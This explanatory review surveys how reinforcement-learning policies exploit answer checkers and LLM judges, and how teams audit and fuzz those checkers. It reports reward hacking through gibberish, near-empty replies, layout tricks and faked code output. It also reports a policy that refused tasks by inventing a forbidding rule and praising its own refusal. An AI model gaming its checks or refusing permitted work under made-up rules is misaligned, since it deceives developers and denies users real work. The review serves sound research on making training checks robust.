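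DeepSeek-R1 popularized reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Checking the Checkers*, DeepSeek rewarded reasoning with rules instead of a learned reward model because rules are harder to hack. Unlike the preference models that Gao and colleagues tested, a rule that checks whether a number equals 72 gives the same verdict however far the policy has moved.

A checker can make no mistakes and still not check what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* describes logic puzzles in which the model should find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels come out right. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

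### A right answer from wrong reasoning

An answer checker doesn't examine the steps that led to the answer, so it accepts a lucky guess. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists ways that faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer, besides errors that cancel out. A pattern derived from a mistaken analysis of a game can hold for every number in the question's range. In one solution, the model solves a wrong equation, gets $-827$, then gives the correct value, 73, in the next step.

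The form of the question can also hide an error. In another of its examples, the model calculates a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. Some competitions ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator so that the answer is a whole number. Both fractions give 29, so a checker that compares only the sums would accept the wrong one.

How often this matters depends on how hard the question is. Let $v$ be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and suppose these always reach the right answer. Let $g$ be the chance that flawed reasoning reaches it anyway. Among right answers, the share with flawed reasoning is

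$$\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v + (1-v)\,g}$$

If 10% of solutions with flawed reasoning still reach the right answer, flawed reasoning lies behind 6% of right answers when 60% of all solutions are sound, but 66% when only 5% are. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time. A matching answer is therefore not enough for a student who wants to learn the method or an engineer who will apply it to other numbers.

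Asking the same question with different numbers can expose a method that worked by accident. Marking individual steps is more direct, but people find it hard. *Checking the Checkers* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of marks for single steps in mathematical solutions. A formal proof avoids such errors because Lean has to accept every step. But if the model writes an informal solution and a formal proof separately, the proof is no evidence that the informal solution is sound.

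### Which check to use

Which check to use depends first on what is available. An answer checker suits a question with one short answer and a trusted reference, and it takes almost no compute to run. Testing a program requires inputs with known outputs, and a slow but trusted program can supply the outputs for testing a faster one. A theorem usually has no final answer to match, so an automatic check needs a formal statement, which is much easier to write if mathlib already defines the objects involved.

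Where there is still a choice, the cost of each kind of error should decide it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ the false positive and false negative rates, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ the costs of accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. The average cost per answer is

$$(1-p)\,\rho^+ c^+ + p\,\rho^- c^-$$

Suppose 70% of a model's programs are right. A short test suite accepts 15% of the wrong programs and rejects none of the right ones, while a strict suite accepts 1% of the wrong programs but rejects 5% of the right ones. If each error counts as one unit of loss, the average loss per program is similar, at 0.045 for the short suite and 0.038 for the strict one. If accepting a wrong program counts as 100 units, as it might in payroll software, and rejecting a right one still counts as one, the strict suite is better, at 0.34 against 4.5. If rejecting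 a right program counts as ten units and accepting a wrong one counts as one, the short suite is better, at 0.045 against 0.353.

False negatives usually do little harm when a system can try again. If a checker rejected right answers independently 10.4% of the time, it would reject four in a row about once in 8,500 cases. But if it can't parse the format of the reference answer, it may reject every right answer to that question, and further attempts are wasted. False negatives do more harm in a published comparison. Two models that are both right 80% of the time will score 76% and 64% if the checker rejects 5% of one's right answers and 20% of the other's because of formatting. Having a person or a language model recheck the rejected answers would correct most of that difference.

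When accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a formal proof is worth the extra work if its statement and definitions are short enough for an expert to read in full. If they run to thousands of lines, checking them is a substantial task, and the team should plan for it before relying on the proof.

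## Using a language model as the checker

A language model can check answers that a fixed rule can't, such as a paragraph of prose or a right answer in an unexpected form. But it grades any text it receives, and the text's appearance can affect the grade. The question "Is this answer correct?" specifies what the model should judge, but whether its reply measures correctness depends on the labels it was trained on and the information it is given when grading.

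| Design | What the training labels record | What it sees when marking |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Whether each solution reached the known final answer | The question and the solution |
| Process reward model | Whether each step is right, in the judgement of a person or another model | The question and the solution up to that step |
| Generative verifier | Whether the solution is right, with a written check that leads to that verdict | The question and the solution |
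| Judge with a reference answer | Often nothing, because developers only prompt it; otherwise, usually a larger model's verdicts | The question, the reference answer and the response |

### Labels for final answers and for single steps

Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, each labelled only by whether its final answer was correct. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and picking the highest-scoring one raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall when there were more than 400 solutions to choose from. A small verifier also worked well on solutions from a much larger model, so the team suspected it was using coarse heuristics instead of checking the work.

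Outcome verifiers remain useful for ranking, as in the combined voting method of Montgomery and colleagues, but they can err mainly by accepting wrong answers or mainly by rejecting right ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels, the PRM800K dataset. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current version of the reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. The team multiplied the probabilities that each step was right to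 get the solution's score, the probability that every step was right. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 17%.

When this model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. It beat an outcome verifier and majority voting, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. The two verifiers were trained on different data, but the one trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to pick answers and deliberately didn't train a policy on them.

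Later attempts to use a language model as the checker have gone badly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with a process reward model's scores as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The problems were very hard for a model that small, so the low accuracy is unsurprising, but a sound reward would have stayed low too. The paper attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style. Training against one process reward model produced elaborate but faulty reasoning, while training against another produced answers with so little content that they contained no step to mark wrong.

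Rewording a solution barely changed either model's scores, so a simple test before training would have been partly reassuring. Both models were less reliable at judging logic. One usually still gave a solution a high score when Tiwari and colleagues paired it with an unrelated question.

For the same reason, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training with such a reward in *VeriGate*'s experiments cut one policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. *VeriGate* also tests keeping a correctness check as the reward and using the process reward model only when every attempt at a question has failed. GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from those questions, and limiting the step scores to them avoided the reward hacking. As of 2026, the evidence better supports using a process reward model to rank solutions or supplement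 a correctness check than using it as the only reward.

### Verifiers that reason before the verdict

Outcome verifiers and process reward models usually turn a text straight into a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write out its check of the text and then answer yes or no.

In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for one streaming service and gets 20% off two others that normally cost $10 each, so he spends $26 and saves $34. The solution being checked treated $10 as the combined price of the two discounted services, so it counted $8 for them instead of $16 and concluded that he saves $42. A verifier that outputs only a score gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the two services, got $16, and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

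To produce training examples, the team had another language model write checks while looking at a reference solution, then kept the checks that reached the right verdict. The trained verifier didn't see a reference solution. Its score was the average probability of "yes" over 32 separately written checks. Selecting answers by this score raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers trained only on school mathematics also raised the share of the much harder MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%.

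Current reasoning models can write such checks without special training, so the design is now common. Its weakness is that a verifier without a reference answer has to work out much of the problem itself. *Checking the Checkers* describes one such verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If the 17% and 49.0% rates applied to the same question, the verifier would accept 83% of wrong answers and 51% of right ones, so a pass would be evidence that the answer was wrong.

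### Rule checkers and model checkers compared

The VerifyBench results showed that most judges do better when they can see the reference answer, because they only have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues examined whether such judges also provide good rewards for training.

Their rule checkers rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected many right ones, so the team built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. They used it to train a seven-billion-parameter policy. With rules alone, the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests peaked at 55.0%. With an ordinary small reasoning model as the second checker, it peaked at 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

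They then fine-tuned that second checker to be more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. Despite these gains, after about 450 steps of training with this checker, the policy's reward shot up while its true accuracy didn't. The policy had learned to give single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The policy's best accuracy before this happened was 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone.

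The hybrid design gave no protection here. The rules correctly rejected the gibberish, but every answer they reject goes to the language model, so a false positive by the model becomes the final verdict. Checking by rule first only prevents the model from rejecting answers that the rules accept.

Huang and colleagues measured the true reward by having GPT-4o compare a sample of 1,000 answers with the reference answers at each checkpoint. GPT-4o is also a judge, but it agreed closely with two people on 1,000 ordinary examples. Its scores fell as the fine-tuned checker's rose, so the exploit that raised the checker's scores evidently didn't work on GPT-4o.

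The discriminative checker xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more reliable than the generative checkers. When a three-billion-parameter version was used for training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the true one throughout. In a separate test with 13 kinds of planted non-answer, the generative checkers accepted as many as 77.9% of one kind, while xVerify's acceptance rates in the main results were 1.1% or less. Size doesn't explain the difference, because an even smaller xVerify model did just as well.

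Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning exposes a checker to manipulation by the policy, since the answer under review can influence each sentence the checker writes. But reasoning also catches errors like the $8 bundle. The training result for xVerify comes from a single policy, so it is better evidence that a discriminative checker can resist manipulation than that one always will.

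### Accepting almost nothing as an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 94% of the outputs had turned into one empty opening phrase.

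The team then gave near-empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. None of these responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. These are the averages that *Checking the Checkers* gives for four of the judges:

| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

These judges are now old, and the rate varied widely between models. Larger models didn't reliably have lower rates. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking the majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the results worse. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference, helped substantially.

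Zhao and colleagues also retrained judges, using 160,000 examples labelled by Qwen2.5-72B and another 20,000 examples that contained only the opening sentence of a solution and were labelled as wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, including kinds absent from the added data, and the smaller judge's verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's. But the test used fixed responses, so it didn't show whether training a policy against the new judges would expose new weaknesses.

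### A layout that raised the marks

Non-empty answers can also mislead a judge that has the reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that learned to do this through formatting. Su trained each of four language models on four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on GPT-4o's verdicts on its answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions for which GPT-4o had access to the reference answers. Su also used GPT-4o to grade the model's answers to SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which was not used in training.

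Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred steps. Over the same period, judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95%. None of the other 15 runs followed this pattern.

At the end of training, Su used a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions to check whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference. Of the answers GPT-4o marked correct, 85% did not contain it, so most of the passes were false. (The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but its table counts all answers.) Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o passed so many fewer answers here than on the training curve.

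Word matching is a crude test, but it didn't cause the gap. Before this training, the reference appeared in 8.0% of the model's answers and GPT-4o marked 5.3% correct, so the two measures roughly agreed. The judge was also consistent. When Su ran it five times on the same answers, it gave at least 95% of them the same mark every time.

The layout of the answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context", compared with at most 13%. Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing the content. The judged accuracy of those answers rose by 7 to 13 points, and by as much as 17 points when a newer model did the reformatting. This test assumes that the reformatting models didn't correct any answers, which would also have raised the scores.

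Reformatting usually lowered the marks of the policy that had found the layout, though in one of four tests it raised them by 10 points. Su concludes that the policy's high marks depended on its particular formatting.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with five lines that ask only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has not seen the problem again in many later runs. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the old judge caused trouble in only one run of 16. If the new judge failed at the same rate, there would be a 27% chance of seeing no trouble in 20 runs, and that chance would fall below 5% only after about 47 runs.

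### When the judge reasons and the policy learns from it

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested reasoning judges on tasks that have no reference answer. They followed the design Gao and colleagues had used for preference models. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the gold judge and scored the quality of answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. Accuracy was one of several criteria in the gold judge's instructions, so these were judges of overall quality, closer to preference models than to correctness verifiers.

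Judges that gave a score without reasoning led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies received nearly full marks from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and giving a judge written marking criteria didn't prevent it.

When the judges reasoned first, the policies' gold scores kept rising, but one policy had learned to refuse the task, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. All of the roughly 100 answers the team read followed this pattern. The gold judge gave them high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy beat the baseline model's answers 89.6% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

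Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did little to predict these results. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 on the team's measure of agreement, and the reasoning judge with four billion scored 85.9, yet only training against the first produced the familiar fall in gold scores. The reasoning judges that worked had learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges that learned from the scores alone led to ordinary reward hacking. A plausible explanation is that the judges that worked had copied the gold judge closely enough to give high scores to the same bad answers. A second, stronger judge is therefore not an independent check on a training run if the first judge learned from it.

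### Judges and their own mistakes

Many developers use the same language model to answer questions and to mark the answers. If the model favours its own work, it will mark its wrong answers too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, in medical evaluation, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. But the panel's opinion doesn't prove how good an answer is, so a judge may be right to prefer its own.

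*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from harmful self-preference, where the preferred answer is wrong. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

Such a preference could simply mean that the judge is out of its depth. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let $s_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one, and $s_{\text{other}}$ the probability when the wrong answer comes from the other model. Self-preference is then the average of

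$$s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}$$

On questions about long passages, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it was 7.6 points more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers, so it was a poor judge but not biased towards itself. Across four earlier sets of experiments, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Some bias remained in several models. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, still favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points on general instructions.

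Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found a much stronger effect with questions about medical images. Six fairly small models, asked whether an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer, accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. The team then had each model judge every other model's errors, and adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers and how convincing each error was. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepted 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

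These results are easier to reconcile if the cause is a mistake shared by the answer and the check, rather than a bias toward the model's own answers. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. A model that misreads an X-ray will probably misread it again when it checks its answer. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers on whether they were wrong, but not on whether they contained the same mistake. Their tasks were also mostly text, where a second reading may be more useful.

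Whatever the cause, a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Repeated review doesn't fix this. When the models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, at least two thirds of the initially wrong answers in every dataset ended up wrong but accepted, and at most 5.9% ended up right. A panel of different models is better, but by less than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

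### How well the remedies hold during training

The argument for using language models as checkers is that all these failures have remedies. With a reference answer, the checker doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Reasoning lets it find subtle errors, and training it on answers that have fooled it (adversarial training) fixes known weaknesses. The evidence for this is strong on fixed sets of answers, but there is much less evidence from using the checker to train a policy, which keeps producing new kinds of answer.

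Reference answers help there too, but they aren't enough. The judges had them in Su's run, in the collapse Zhao and colleagues describe, and in the failed run by Huang and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary answers also matters. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. The gains from better checkers have been modest. xVerify is far more accurate than a common rule checker, but improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points. TinyV, which consults a small model when the rules reject an answer, added 2.6 to 2.8 points.

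The evidence on whether reasoning helps the checker is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found little benefit from asking ordinary models to reason step by step. Neither study trained a policy on the verdicts. Liu and colleagues did, and found that longer reasoning led to higher gold scores, but the answers that earned those scores were worthless.

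Adversarial training has the most direct support. In *Checking the Checkers*, policies collapsed in eight training runs because they had found responses that the judge wrongly accepted. After the researchers retrained the judge on such responses, none of the eight collapsed, and the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. But a fresh search still found responses that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a policy that searches longer or more skilfully could still fool them.

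Only seven of the 58 studies in that synthesis tested a defence of this kind while a policy was learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. There is therefore little evidence about how well today's strongest judges would withstand having today's strongest policies trained against them.

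## Auditing a checker before and during training

Every checker described so far makes mistakes, so before training on one, a team has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate. The rates at which a checker accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones are enough to estimate how much random mistakes will slow training. They don't show whether training will teach the policy to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts, which can ruin a run even if such answers are uncommon at the start.

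### How much of the signal survives

The J index, introduced earlier as Youden's index, can be written in terms of a checker's two error rates:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As before, $\rho^+$ is the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. J is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

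J also sets the strength of the signal in GRPO, which marks each answer against the rest of its group. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers is right. The checker accepts a share $a = p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+$ of all answers, so in a large group the average reward is $a$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. Right answers earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$, so the gap between their average adjustments is

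$$\frac{(1-\rho^- - a) - (\rho^+ - a)}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}} = \frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

*Checking the Checkers* gives the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two checkers on MATH-500. The last two columns apply the formula to them:

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J | Gap if half the answers are right | Gap if a tenth are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
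| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| Model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

When half the answers are right, the model verifier preserves about half the signal, in line with its J. When only a tenth are right, it preserves less than a third, because most of the group is wrong answers and the verifier rewards many of them. J alone therefore understates the harm false positives do on hard questions.

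Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result and tested it by randomly flipping unit-test verdicts while a three-billion-parameter model learned to write Python. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with true verdicts, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, 13.4% with a J of 0 and 0.16% with a J of −0.1. With a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives, which fits the formula for a model that starts out mostly wrong.

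Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. Their noisy runs stopped before catching up with the clean one, so the experiment doesn't settle this. By their own analysis, the claim also doesn't hold with a KL penalty, because the policy then settles at a point that depends on J, and longer training doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

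### Random errors

A policy can learn nearly as well when its checker makes frequent random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and, with a set probability, flipped every test result for a group of answers. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average validation score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0. With 30% flipped, it fell by about two points. With only 90 validation problems, the 95% interval for the difference from the clean run at 20% is wide, from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

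Flipping the checker's verdicts on a whole group of answers exactly reverses that group's adjustments. If that happens 20% of the time, the average adjustment is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times the clean one, so it is still in the right direction. Flipping verdicts on single answers distorts the comparisons within a group and seems to do more harm. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 86.4 with single answers flipped and 89.1 with whole groups flipped, although J is 0.8 in both cases. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so their results don't cover a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

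Models also differ in how many flipped rewards they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

A team can also overrate a bad checker. In another experiment in the same synthesis, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. With random rewards, other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that a checker works, unless the team has trained the same model on random rewards and seen a much smaller rise.

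### Errors that training can spread

A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a keyword. Training can't make random errors more frequent, but it can make systematic errors more frequent by teaching the policy to use the keyword.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds by planting faults in an otherwise perfect checker for sums with decimals. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

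| Planted fault | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

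The "Certainly" and "python" habits both earned full reward. After opening with "Certainly", the model mostly worked through the sum correctly, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average adjustment a perfect checker would give to the starting model's answers that contain the pattern. If half of all answers are right, a right answer gets $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$. A pattern whose answers are right 60% of the time then has a conditional advantage of $+0.2$, and one whose answers are right 10% of the time has $-0.8$. In general, when a common pattern was rewarded, accuracy leveled off too low if the pattern's conditional advantage was positive and collapsed if it was negative.

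Two phrases tested on OLMo3-7B show why J couldn't have predicted this. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the starting model's answers and "reason step by" in 12.8%, so a checker that accepted either phrase alone would have started with a J of nearly 0.9, about the same as the rule checker on MATH-500. The model had 68% accuracy after being rewarded for "to the result", but only 2% after being rewarded for "reason step by", because it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

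Removing some of a checker's errors can make the trained policy less accurate. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy's accuracy levelled off when the checker accepted values slightly above or below the correct one. When they narrowed the accepted range to one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because training now pushed its answers in one direction.

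False negatives were much less dangerous. A checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen, which learned to answer in Chinese.

These were planted faults in simple arithmetic, and real checkers can have several faults at once. The outcome also depended on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so the fault that ruined the other models didn't affect it. A team therefore has to test the checker and the policy together.

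### What the training log can't reveal

Training can multiply errors, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that, in general, this can't be detected from the training log. The paper analyzes accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Let $a$ again be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and let $h$ be the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the policy is right on a share $a(1-h)$ of its answers. Writing $\dot a$ and $\dot h$ for the rates at which the two shares change, correctness falls while reward rises when $\dot a$ is positive and

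$$a\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot a$$

The left-hand side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right-hand side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, average reward rises but accuracy falls from 48% to 42%.

When a checker accepts wrong answers, training on them can also make more such errors likely. The larger their share of the rewarded answers, the more they influence the next update. An update that favours right answers over rejected ones can also favour accepted errors, if the model produces right answers and accepted errors in similar ways. In a small simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

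The training log alone can't show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. Suppose two training runs have the same questions, verifier, starting policy and algorithm, but every accepted answer is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so any given log is equally likely in both runs, and an alarm based only on the log is equally likely to go off in either. For the same reason, no method based only on the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the rejection of right answers.

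The proof assumes that the log is the only source of information. It doesn't rule out detecting errors by reading the accepted answers, because someone who recognizes gibberish is also using their knowledge of what a real answer looks like. It does rule out detecting errors from reward curves, acceptance rates or gradients alone, however complete the records are.

### Using audits to correct training

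An audit determines whether an accepted answer is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to adjust each training update. The method finds the direction that would make the audited errors less likely, removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. The acceptance rate then grows as fast as before, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

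The guarantee requires a fixed verifier with no false negatives, exact gradients and very small steps. The audits have to be correct and cover every error that the policy produces and the verifier accepts, and the correction has to outweigh the reward's effect. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

The method still worked in a small experiment that broke some of them. The experiment trained a language model with half a billion parameters on the digit-replacement task from the opening section, in which the verifier checks only the last pair of digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random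 quarter of them were audited. This was an easy case, with one known shortcut and perfect audits, so it doesn't show how much auditing a large training run would need.

### Testing the checker on wrong answers

A checker can be tested before there is a policy to train. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls. Fuzzing means giving a program many awkward inputs to expose its faults. The method alters answers, runs each altered answer through both the checker and a stricter one, and saves the cases that only the original checker accepts, which show what to repair.

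Ray tested a mathematics checker that took the first number in a response as the answer, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. When Ray required a clearly marked final answer, it accepted 28. A check for contradictory answers made no difference, but a tighter numerical comparison reduced the count to zero. For tool calls, checking argument values helped most, cutting the number of wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500.

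Ray built these checkers to be faulty and designed the wrong answers around known faults, so the figures aren't estimates of how often real checkers fail. The zero applies only to the cases tested. But math-verify, a widely used open checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses when Ray ran some of the same cases through it. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a proper final answer.

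A stricter checker accepted all 40 right responses and none of the other 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for math-verify. Another tool accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them. A team should count unreadable answers separately from those the checker read and rejected, and include plenty of right answers in unusual forms in the audit.

For its own checker, a team can start with these changes:

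- Put the correct value in the working and a different one in the final answer.
- Give two final answers that contradict each other.
- Change the sign, the unit or the last digit.
- Submit an empty answer, a single symbol or only an opening phrase.
- For code, print the expected output without computing it, or hard-code the results of the visible tests.

### Forecasting which fault the policy will find

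Fuzzing may turn up more faults than a team has time to repair. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the result the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{answers per training step} \times P(\text{pattern}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{pattern})$$

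Suppose a training step has 256 answers. If 0.5% of them are only a bracket and the judge accepts those 90% of the time, that pattern earns about 1.2 rewards per step. If 2% are only the phrase "Thought process:" and the judge accepts those 60% of the time, that pattern earns about 3.1. The judge's error rate is higher on the bracket, but the policy is likely to exploit the phrase first because it earns more reward in total.

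Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns, seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in two. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule and recorded a new forecast before training, and three of the four forecasts were right.

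Exploitation happened only on hard questions, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because GRPO gives a passing answer more weight when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, a single passing answer gets an adjustment of $+2.65$, while six passing answers get only $+0.58$ each. A worthless answer that the judge wrongly passes therefore has the most influence where real solutions are rare, so a team should measure exposure on its hardest questions.

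The forecasts have been tested only under unusual conditions. The policy naturally produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. Without that addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Exposure also covers only the patterns on the list, and it predicts the first exploit rather than later ones. In several runs, the first exploit was later overtaken by a pattern that the judge accepted more often. A team that repairs one fault should therefore measure the others again on the changed policy.

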